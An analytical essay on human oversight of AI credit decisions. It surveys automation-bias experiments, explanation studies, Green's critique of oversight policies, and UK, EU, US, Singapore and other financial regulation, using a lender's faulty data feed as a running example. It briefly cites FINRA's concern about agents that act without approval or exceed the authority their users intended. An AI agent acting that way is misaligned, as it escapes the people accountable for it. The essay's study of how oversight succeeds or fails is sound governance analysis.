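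Later medical trials fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reviews a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' scores, but physicians using AI still didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

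Evidence from real financial decisions is more favourable to people. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which a human banker had the final say over AI investment advice. The results went against the worry that bankers would inefficiently override good advice. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

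The lender's reviewers never meet the applicants and so have little soft information, which means they may add less than those loan officers did. Su et al. (2025, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*) registered a trial that gives an AI assistant to a random group of a bank's loan officers. The trial may provide a more direct test and was due to end in September 2026.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either the person or the system could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the last, which is the most demanding. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents a few disastrous decisions.

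Suppose the lender's reviewers check all 3,050 refusals on a day with the faulty feed. They reverse half of the 50 wrong refusals but also 2% of the 3,000 right ones. They would then approve 25 good applicants and 60 whom the lender should have refused. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the firm can't judge it by counting only the errors its reviewers catch and not the ones they introduce.

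### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions on five invented credit applications each. Three of the five decisions were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm used false data, a record of a debt collection account that didn't exist. In another, it relied on a single fact and ignored favourable evidence such as an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

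Participants saw one of four explanations. The table shows the percentage who judged each decision correctly, calculated from the rounded results.

| Decision | All the available data, with averages for past applicants | The inputs used and their importance | A combination of the two | The combination plus the exact decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
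| Wrong because of false data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Wrong because it relied on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong because it ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Information about how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at noticing false data but worse at noticing bad reasoning. When people were also given the exact rule, they did worse on all three wrong decisions. Belton and colleagues suggest that people may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule without asking whether the rule made sense. The extra detail may also have made the errors harder to see. Participants who saw how the algorithm worked felt more confident about challenging decisions, although they judged the decisions less accurately overall.

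The participants were consumers, and 60% of the decisions they saw were wrong, so a professional reviewer might perform quite differently. They could also see the applicant's true details, and the false data was the only error they could check directly. The lender's reviewer can't check the data this way, but if she had the applicant's card statements and an explanation that included utilisation, she would know which figure to check.

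This fits the earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A reviewer can check a language model's claim that page 4 of a bank statement shows a missed payment by turning to that page. To check a claim that the applicant shows "signs of financial strain", she would have to read the whole statement, and she may just believe the claim instead.

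In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions significantly more often when a language model added a neutral explanation. Explanations written to be the most persuasive had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Following predictions more often is harmful only when they are wrong, but a reviewer whose job is to find wrong predictions should be wary of anything that makes her agree more readily.

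Some people would rather not see an explanation of an AI's predictions. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of default. Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely financial or the researchers hid the borrowers' demographics. Paying a lender's reviewers according to profit may therefore discourage them from looking for discrimination.

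### Rare errors and time pressure

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a working system would. The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms, while only 0.5% of the lender's decisions are wrong. People are worse at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a loan file is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct refusals in a row probably expects the next one to be correct.

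Boredom can make this worse. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for her to act. The lender's reviewers have more time, but they may be in their fourth hour of reading nearly identical files.

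Time pressure seems to have less predictable effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts accepted wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they had to hurry. The study had too few usable cases for a proper statistical test. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Giving the lender's reviewers ten minutes per file instead of five would probably help only if they had something to check the figures against.

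### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may also get worse at doing the task without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

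This wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall. Colonoscopy also depends on spotting small visual details on a moving screen, and it is unclear whether financial judgement fades in the same way or as quickly. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats loss of skill as a long-term risk, because doctors who rely on AI get fewer chances to practise diagnosis.

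The lender should still take the risk seriously because its fallback depends on people who can judge applications without the system. If reviewers never do so, they may be too slow or inaccurate when the manager switches it off, and new reviewers may never learn the skill. The lender could have every reviewer decide a few applications a week before seeing the system's score or decision. This would keep them in practice and show how often they disagree with the system.

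### Ben Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and uses evidence like this to criticise the reliance on human oversight. He argues that one of the policies' two main flaws is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice, override good advice and sometimes add biases of their own.

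The second flaw follows from the first. If a policy permits a risky algorithm because a human will oversee it, and the human can't do so effectively, the policy makes a flawed system look safe. It also lets the agency and the company that built the system shift blame to the overseer, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Green concludes that institutions should carry more of the burden. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would be able to review its case.

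Green was writing about governments, but his argument applies to the lender. If the lender tells customers that people review its decisions, they may accept the system more readily. But if the reviewers can't recognise a false utilisation figure, that promise makes the system look safer without protecting anyone from this error.

Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee AI well. The cadets accepted little bad advice, and more than nine in ten participants in the FCA experiment caught the false data. But a firm that has never tested its own reviewers can't assume they would do as well. Green's critics therefore need to show which changes make oversight work, and how well.

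### Can better oversight answer him?

One option is to redesign the task so that people must decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't remove the problem, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still changed 38 right answers to wrong ones. It also wouldn't help with the lender's feed, because the reviewer would base her own decision on the same 0.9.

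Firms can also encourage reviewers to question the system's recommendations. In a field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The article comes from the university of Tian Lu, who worked on the study, *The Power of Disagreement*. The study is unusually relevant because its participants were loan officers at work. Reviewers could also concentrate on cases where their judgement matters most. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had better experiences when they focused on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses than when they checked everything.

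Selecting and training overseers has had mixed results. West Point cadets accepted bad advice less often than the public, but they were still reluctant to accept good advice. It is unclear whether their training made the difference, since cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT misled them. Training might work better if it taught people about a particular system's typical faults, because reviewers can't work out which file to doubt from a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

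Another approach is to plant errors in reviewers' work and count how many they catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The lender could add files with false utilisation figures, as long as no letters go out for those files. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Planted errors would help with this because the right answer is already known.

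Planted errors may improve performance as well as measure it. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. But reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and a firm that plants only familiar errors learns little about how its reviewers would handle a new one.

A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If each misses half the errors, together they would miss only a quarter. But two reviewers who see the same false figure will probably both fail to notice that it's false. The second reviewer should therefore have different information, such as the applicant's statements, and shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision.

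AI tools can help reviewers too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases, with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations available. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The treatment group saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show whether the reminder, the signals or both helped.

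In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model wrote analyses for people predicting incomes or reoffending. An algorithm chose which analyses to show, and it chose ones that contradicted the AI's recommendation more often when that recommendation was wrong. As a result, people made more accurate decisions. But such tools need some independent sign of an error. If three more language models were given the lender's file, all three would be given the same 0.9. Language models may also rely too heavily on other software, a problem that *Trusting the Tool* investigates in AI systems that check code for security flaws.

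Finally, institutions can test and supervise how people and AI work together. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend monitoring joint decisions, recording why people override the AI, and giving those people data on their own performance and biases. Walter (2023) goes further and would use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. These proposals are sensible given the experiments, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't test whether they work.

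Anyone who gives this last reply accepts most of Green's argument. The lender shouldn't claim human review as a safeguard until it has measured which errors its reviewers catch and which decisions they wrongly reverse. If they catch five of 100 planted data errors, the lender should fix its data checks instead of asking the reviewers to concentrate harder.

### Investigating an error is a different task

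Nearly all these experiments test whether people catch an error while making a decision. The accountable manager's work mostly begins after he learns that something went wrong. He then has days instead of minutes, and his engineers can replay decisions, question the supplier and compare records. A reviewer's failure to spot one false figure among thousands is therefore weak evidence of whether he could trace it afterwards.

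People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so the manager investigating the error may judge a reviewer too harshly. He may also settle on the first plausible cause, such as the new model the lender installed on Monday evening. There is little evidence on how well people trace such errors, but even the experts who traced failed runs of AI agents by hand were unsure about some of their answers.

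The case for keeping detailed records and replaying decisions therefore rests more on reasoning and individual investigations than on controlled trials with human investigators. It is unclear how often a competent team with good records would find the right cause, or how long it would take.

The lender could test this itself by having an engineer introduce a fault into a copy of the system and give the records to colleagues who don't know what the fault is. One team might receive only the figures the model used, while another also gets the supplier's original figures. The lender could repeat this with several faults and compare how often each team found the cause, how long it took, and how confident it was in its wrong answers.

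## What oversight do financial regulators demand, and from whom?

Most financial regulators hold somebody responsible for the result and leave the method to the firm. They rarely specify how many files a firm must review or which alarms it must set. Their rules differ in who is responsible, what that person must be able to do, and whether the regulator can punish anyone for ignoring them.

### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

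The UK goes further than most countries in naming the individuals responsible. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The people who run a firm need approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business they answer for.

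Regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to meet either the duty of responsibility or the conduct rules, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The duty of responsibility requires managers to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area from occurring or continuing. The conduct rules require them, among other things, to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation.

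To use the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened;
3. he didn't take the steps that a person in his position could reasonably be expected to take.

A wrong refusal isn't automatically a breach, so the FCA would first have to show that the lender broke a rule, such as the Consumer Duty or the requirement to have adequate systems and controls. It could then easily show that the manager was responsible for the area if his statement of responsibilities covers automated lending. Most of the argument would be about whether he took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The FCA would ask what he knew, what he should have found out, and what he did about it. The FCA has said in its guidance that it won't judge managers with hindsight, which matters here because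 a check on the supplier's figures looks much more obvious after the feed has failed.

The word "continuing" also matters, because a manager who acts reasonably when he approves a system might act unreasonably a month later if he ignores many complaints about it.

The UK has no senior manager role specifically for AI, and the FCA and the PRA have told Parliament that they don't think it needs one. Addleshaw Goddard expects many firms to look first to the head of operations, who usually runs technology, and to the chief risk officer when assigning responsibility for AI. But it doubts that the head of a business area could escape responsibility by pointing to either of them. At the lender, the person in charge of loan applications would have to answer for how AI decides them, even if somebody else bought the software.

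The PRA is more specific about models at some larger banks. In its 2023 supervisory statement on model risk management (a bank's procedures for testing, approving, monitoring and correcting its models), it expects each of these banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for those procedures, keep an inventory of its models and have them independently checked.

Senior managers may delegate work, but the conduct rules require them to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. Software isn't a person, so managers probably can't defend themselves by saying that they delegated the decisions to a capable model. They would have to show that they had chosen suitable people to monitor the model and that those people were doing so.

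The reviewers aren't senior managers, but most employees of UK financial firms must follow basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. A regulator could therefore take action against a careless reviewer. But the FCA's guidance emphasises personal culpability, which should protect a reviewer who had five minutes per file and no way to check the figure.

### The TSB case

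The PRA has fined a senior manager over a technology failure that did not involve AI. The case shows how a regulator judges a manager who relied on a supplier.

TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it, TSB decided to move to a new platform built and operated by SABIS, Sabadell's group of technology companies. SABIS in turn relied on other suppliers. TSB moved most of its services in a single weekend in April 2018. The data transferred safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches were affected. Some of the problems lasted for months.

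Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and the senior manager responsible for its relationship with SABIS. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS sent a letter on 5 April, before the move, saying it was confident that the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. The letter also referred to confirmations that SABIS had received, or expected to receive, from its own important suppliers. Abarca then assured TSB in writing that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the bank could rely on the letter.

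The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the letter and the suppliers' confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation, and the suppliers had added caveats to theirs. Abarca hadn't checked whether SABIS had examined their confirmations critically, and TSB's board papers didn't include the letter. Some services had moved to the new platform in the preceding months, and every move had run into problems. Abarca still didn't make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

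He had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB believed throughout that they would not go ahead until everything was ready. It still concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. It fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. TSB had paid £48.65 million to the PRA and the FCA a few months before, according to the Bank of England.

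Suppose the supplier of the lender's utilisation feed had written to say that it tested every update. The TSB case suggests that, before relying on the letter, the manager would have to ask what the tests covered and whether anyone had seen the results. If the supplier's figures had caused trouble before, he would have to ask again.

The comparison has limits. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. He was also overseeing a huge project with a known date and months of warning signs, while the lender's supplier changed its software one night without telling anyone. The PRA based its case on its outsourcing rules, and buying standard credit data may not count as outsourcing. The case is therefore a better guide to approving a system than to noticing a fault in one that has run for a year without apparent problems.

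In a 2026 survey about AI by the Bank of England and the FCA, financial firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for 81% of the third-party systems they rated highly material, Legal 500 reports. Some firms may also have tested these systems, but the FCA has found firms that accepted vendors' assurances without challenging or testing them, according to the National Law Review.

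### Parliament asks for a clearer standard

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulators, reported that the FCA and the PRA weren't doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance regulators expect from senior managers when AI may cause harm. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and apparently also that uncertainty about personal liability might be discouraging firms from using AI.

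To illustrate the difficulty, Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned him that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases, and he puts imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but thinks the current regime leaves the matter open.

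More facts would help in judging the manager's decision to launch. At a lender with 10,000 applications a day, 5% is 500 people a day. The decision looks defensible if he discovered the failures on the second day and stopped them. If he had no way of discovering them, his safeguards had a gap that any pilot should have revealed.

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI might change retail financial services. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, includes a chapter on the implications for regulation. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reads much of the review as preparation for a market in which people delegate decisions to AI instead of just getting its help. In research for the review, one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make decisions for them. The firm also notes that accountability, human oversight and redress become much more complex as AI grows more autonomous.

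Mills nevertheless left the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm expected the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI. The FCA welcomed the review and said that relying on these two regimes was critical to keeping pace with change.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026, having promised them in March in response to the Treasury Committee. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they include 20 short case studies and cover AI that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another product or gives to staff to support their decisions.

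It considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their business areas and to take responsibility for its risks from the design stage onwards, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026). They must understand enough to oversee and challenge their staff's work, but they don't have to be experts in every technical detail. The lender's manager, for instance, would need to know that the system depends on an outside figure and to ask what happens if that figure is wrong, but he wouldn't need to calculate a Shapley value.

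The board should set the firm's approach to AI and receive regular information about results. Compliance, risk and audit staff need the expertise to question an AI system and, where appropriate, the authority to intervene. Mondaq's article adds that a firm should be able to name who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. These will often be different people, and a firm that names the same person for both roles may not have thought about what someone in each role can do.

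The FCA is also sceptical about relying on human review. Lewis Silkin summarises its warning that heavy reliance on review can make a firm feel safe while the underlying fault remains. Review can also become a box-ticking exercise. If people keep having to rescue customers from a model's mistakes, the firm should consider changing the model or its use. This approach fits the experimental evidence better than a rule that simply requires a human in the loop.

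Several of the other examples bear directly on the lender's faulty feed:

- Firms should consider contracts that give them notice when a supplier changes a model. The same idea would have covered the feed.
- They should define in advance what triggers human intervention or escalation to someone more senior.
- They should have a fallback. One firm had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the model underneath it.
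- They should keep an inventory of their AI agents, so that somebody knows which agents are running.

In a November statement on AI agents, the FCA said that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whoever built the system, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. Four UK regulators, including the FCA, had already said in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

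Few UK firms seem to give agents much freedom so far. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. More firms had controls on data risks before launch than had monitoring afterwards. The lender's feed worked at launch and failed later, so only monitoring would have caught the failure. The firms that took part in the survey may not represent the whole industry.

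### Does this tell a manager what is enough?

Before the October examples appeared, the CFA Institute backed the FCA's use of existing rules but asked it to define "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" more clearly (Brusnahan, *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*). The examples only partly meet that request. The FCA calls them illustrative and leaves each firm to decide what is proportionate. The lender's manager can learn from them that he should monitor live outcomes, but not whether it is acceptable to take ten days to notice 50 extra refusals a day.

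A numerical limit would probably make matters worse. A limit that suited a bank deciding 10,000 loans a day would make no sense for a mortgage broker with 20 customers, and firms might stop looking for problems once they had met it. The PRA could judge Abarca without one because the weaknesses in his evidence were plain.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty without setting a number. They usually publish enforcement notices when they find that somebody fell short, so managers see few examples of someone who did enough. The FCA could publish an account, without naming the firm, of a serious AI failure after which it decided that the manager had done everything reasonable. That would show other managers what it considers sufficient.

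The examples aren't binding, but they may still matter in a dispute. After October 2026, a manager who never asked his supplier about changes would find it harder to argue that nobody in his position would have thought to ask. The FCA also plans to update the examples as technology develops, so what counts as reasonable may change while a system is running.

The government is separately trying to make the regime cheaper for firms. In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA proposed reforms in two stages. The regulators would first relax some of their own rules, for example by giving firms more time to seek approval for a temporary replacement when a senior manager leaves. The Treasury also proposed legislation that would reduce the number of appointments needing advance approval and take the certification of less senior staff out of statute. These proposals would change how people enter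 their posts and how much paperwork firms do, but would not abolish the duty to take reasonable steps. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the FCA was not seeking new powers over AI for now.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. It is phasing them in, with dates in October 2027 and October 2028. Unlike the FCA's examples, the guidelines set out a single framework for AI, covering accountability, inventories, human oversight and third-party AI.

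Under the draft that MAS put out for consultation in November 2025, the board and senior management are responsible for governing AI risk. The firm identifies where it uses AI, keeps an up-to-date inventory, and assesses the risk of each use by its impact, its complexity, and the firm's reliance on it. In assessing reliance, the firm takes account of how much autonomy the AI has and how much people are involved. Riskier uses require stronger controls, from the choice of data through testing and human oversight to monitoring and changes after launch.

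Keeping these criteria separate is useful because a firm that graded its AI by complexity alone would give the lender's three-input scorecard much less attention than a chatbot that summarises meetings. The scorecard is low on complexity, but it scores high on impact because it affects whether people can borrow, and high on reliance because almost nobody looks at its decisions before they go out.

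An inventory would also help after an error if each entry listed the system's data sources and not just the model's name. The lender could then take just a few minutes to find every other system that used the faulty feed.

A firm's risk management must also cover AI systems built by suppliers. If a supplier won't reveal how its model works, the firm can test the model's outputs itself, restrict its use or choose another product.

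MAS guidelines are not law, and breaking one is neither a criminal offence nor grounds for a civil penalty. But MAS considers how well a firm follows them when assessing its risks, which can affect how closely MAS supervises it. Under MAS's individual accountability guidelines, in force since 2021, firms should identify the senior managers responsible for their main functions. The lender would therefore have a named manager in Singapore too, but without the statutory duty that applies in the UK.

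### The United States

US banking regulators have long treated faulty models as a risk to the bank. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. It asked banks to have objective, well-informed people critically analyze their models, a process it calls "effective challenge". These people need competence, incentives to look for problems, and enough influence to bring about changes. These three requirements closely match three of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed: epistemic access, fitting intentions and causal power.

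In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. It covers a conventional credit-scoring model like the lender's but not an agent that reads bank statements and sends refusal letters, even though the agent is harder to test, replay and explain.

The exclusion doesn't exempt banks that use agents from supervision. Several other requirements still apply:

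- Banks must operate safely and soundly, with internal controls and information systems suited to their size and activities.
- Guidance from 2023 on third-party relationships covers how banks choose, monitor and leave suppliers, including suppliers of AI.
- Fair-lending and consumer protection laws apply to a credit decision whatever technology made it, including the duty to give reasons for a refusal.

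A bank can also voluntarily apply the principles of model risk management to its agents. It would be odd to require an independent test of a three-input scorecard but not of an agent that makes the same decisions. The regulators promised a request for information about the kinds of AI they left out, but this would only gather evidence. Any guidance would come much later, so banks shouldn't wait for it.

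Supervisory guidance does not have the force of law in the United States, and regulators can't penalise a bank simply for departing from it. They can act if the bank's practices are unsafe or break a law. SR 26-2 is written for banks, so it would affect other lenders mainly through contracts with banks that fund or buy their loans.

Brokers have stricter rules. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. The system must include written procedures and put a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) in charge of each type of business. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision, but FINRA can discipline both the firm and the supervisor. In 2024, FINRA told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

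FINRA's oversight report for 2026 discusses agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or take so many steps that their actions are hard to reconstruct. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to monitor what agents can access, and how to track what they do. The report creates no new duties, but a supervisor who can't find out what an agent did would struggle to show that their supervisory system was reasonably designed.

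### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the most detail on what an overseer must be able to do. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares the abilities Article 14 lists with the position of the lender's reviewers.

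| What overseers must be able to do under Article 14 | Can the lender's reviewer do it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results | Only partly. She sees single files, and the fault shows up most clearly in the daily totals |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, if someone has told her about it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She can see that high utilisation lowered the score, but not that the figure is false |
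| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes, for any file she opens |
| Intervene in the system or bring it to a safe stop | Not unless the lender gives her the power to pause refusals |

The provision on automation bias requires the least. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed the biased AI despite a warning, so a firm could make its reviewers fully aware of automation bias without changing their decisions. The requirement that reviewers be able to notice anomalies is stricter and would protect applicants better.

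Article 14 doesn't require one person to have all these abilities. The lender could let the reviewer reverse refusals, give an analyst the daily totals and let the manager stop the system, as long as the three could reach one another quickly.

Article 26 then tells the deployer what to do with the design. It must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
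- ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, insofar as it controls the data;
- monitor the system and tell the provider about problems;
- suspend the system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the logs it controls.

A lender that built its own system has to meet the requirements for both providers and deployers. A lender that bought one could reasonably demand working oversight tools from the provider, but it would still have to choose capable people to oversee the system and give them time to do it.

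The duty on input data does not clearly cover the faulty feed. Utilisation is clearly relevant to credit, and the figures could be representative of applicants in general even if 50 were false. The lender could also argue that the supplier controlled the data. A regulator might reply that the lender chose the feed and could have checked it. But the Act's other requirements, particularly on accuracy and monitoring, would probably give the regulator a stronger case.

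To spare financial firms duplicate work, the EU AI Act treats banks and other financial firms that comply with EU financial law on internal governance as having met Article 26's duty to monitor the AI system. They must still appoint competent overseers. Their existing financial supervisor, which already knows their systems and staff, will normally enforce the Act against them.

The Act places the duties on the organisation, so it doesn't make the reviewer or the manager personally liable for a poor design. An organisation that breaks these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms. Other EU laws hold senior people responsible more directly. DORA, for example, makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk.

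The deadline for EU lenders to comply with Articles 12, 14 and 26 for credit scoring has been delayed to 2 December 2027. It would be sensible to start earlier on anything that has to be designed into the software. A company can train its reviewers in a month, but may need much longer to add a safe stop or proper logs to software built without them.

### Australia, Hong Kong and Canada

Australia's approach is closest to the UK's. Its Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Named "accountable persons" must act with due skill, care and diligence, and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain laws, including those on consumer credit. A regulator can disqualify them, and firms must cut the variable pay of those who fail in their duties. A separate standard on operational risk, CPS 230, requires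 firms to manage risks from the suppliers they depend on. A lender that isn't a bank may fall outside both the regime and the standard.

In August 2024, Hong Kong's banking regulator told banks that their boards and senior management remain accountable for decisions driven by generative AI, and that banks should keep a human in the loop while their use of it is at an early stage. In a November 2024 circular on language models, the securities regulator classed investment advice and research as high-risk uses, for which a person should check the output before it reaches the customer. That check would catch an invented fact in a research note if the person compared it with another source.

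Canada's approach to models differs from that of the United States. Guideline E-23, from the federal regulator of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Firms must keep an inventory of models, grade them by risk, assign people to own and review them, and monitor them in use. E-23 is guidance, but the regulator expects firms to follow it and checks whether they do. A Canadian bank therefore can't exclude an AI model from its model risk programme on the grounds that the model is new.

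### How long must a firm keep the evidence?

Legal minimums for record-keeping vary widely. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list the fields a credit-scoring log must contain. A provider could therefore record the utilisation figure the model used but not the one the supplier sent. The lender's investigators needed both to rule out a fault in the lender's own software.

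Providers and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires, possibly for longer. Six months would be too short for an applicant who discovers the false figure a year later.

In the United States, a creditor must generally keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. That rule would preserve the 0.9, but it might not preserve the version of the model or the code that prepared its inputs, and nobody can reproduce the refusal without them. Separate rules require brokers to keep many records for three or six years.

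The FCA requires firms to keep orderly records that are sufficient for it to monitor their compliance. The rule is flexible, but each firm must decide what is sufficient. The lender's manager would be wise to choose a few old refusals each quarter and ask his engineers to replay them, so that he finds any gaps in the records before a regulator does.

### The lender under each regime

The table applies the regimes to the faulty feed. It assumes that the lender is a bank in each place, that the fault ran for ten days, and that all the texts discussed here are in force. The third column describes what a supervisor would probably ask for. None of the texts mentions a check on credit utilisation.

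| Place | Who answers | What they would need to show | Is the text binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The bank, and the senior manager responsible for automated lending | What the manager asked before approving the feed, how he expected to learn of a fault, and what he did once he knew | The duty and conduct rules are. The FCA's October examples aren't |
| Singapore | The board and senior management | An inventory entry for the system, a risk rating that reflects its autonomy, and controls on outside data | No, but MAS considers compliance when it supervises the bank |
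| United States | The bank, through its board and management | Independent testing of the scoring model and monitoring of its inputs. An agent would fall outside SR 26-2 | SR 26-2 isn't. The laws on safe banking and fair lending are |
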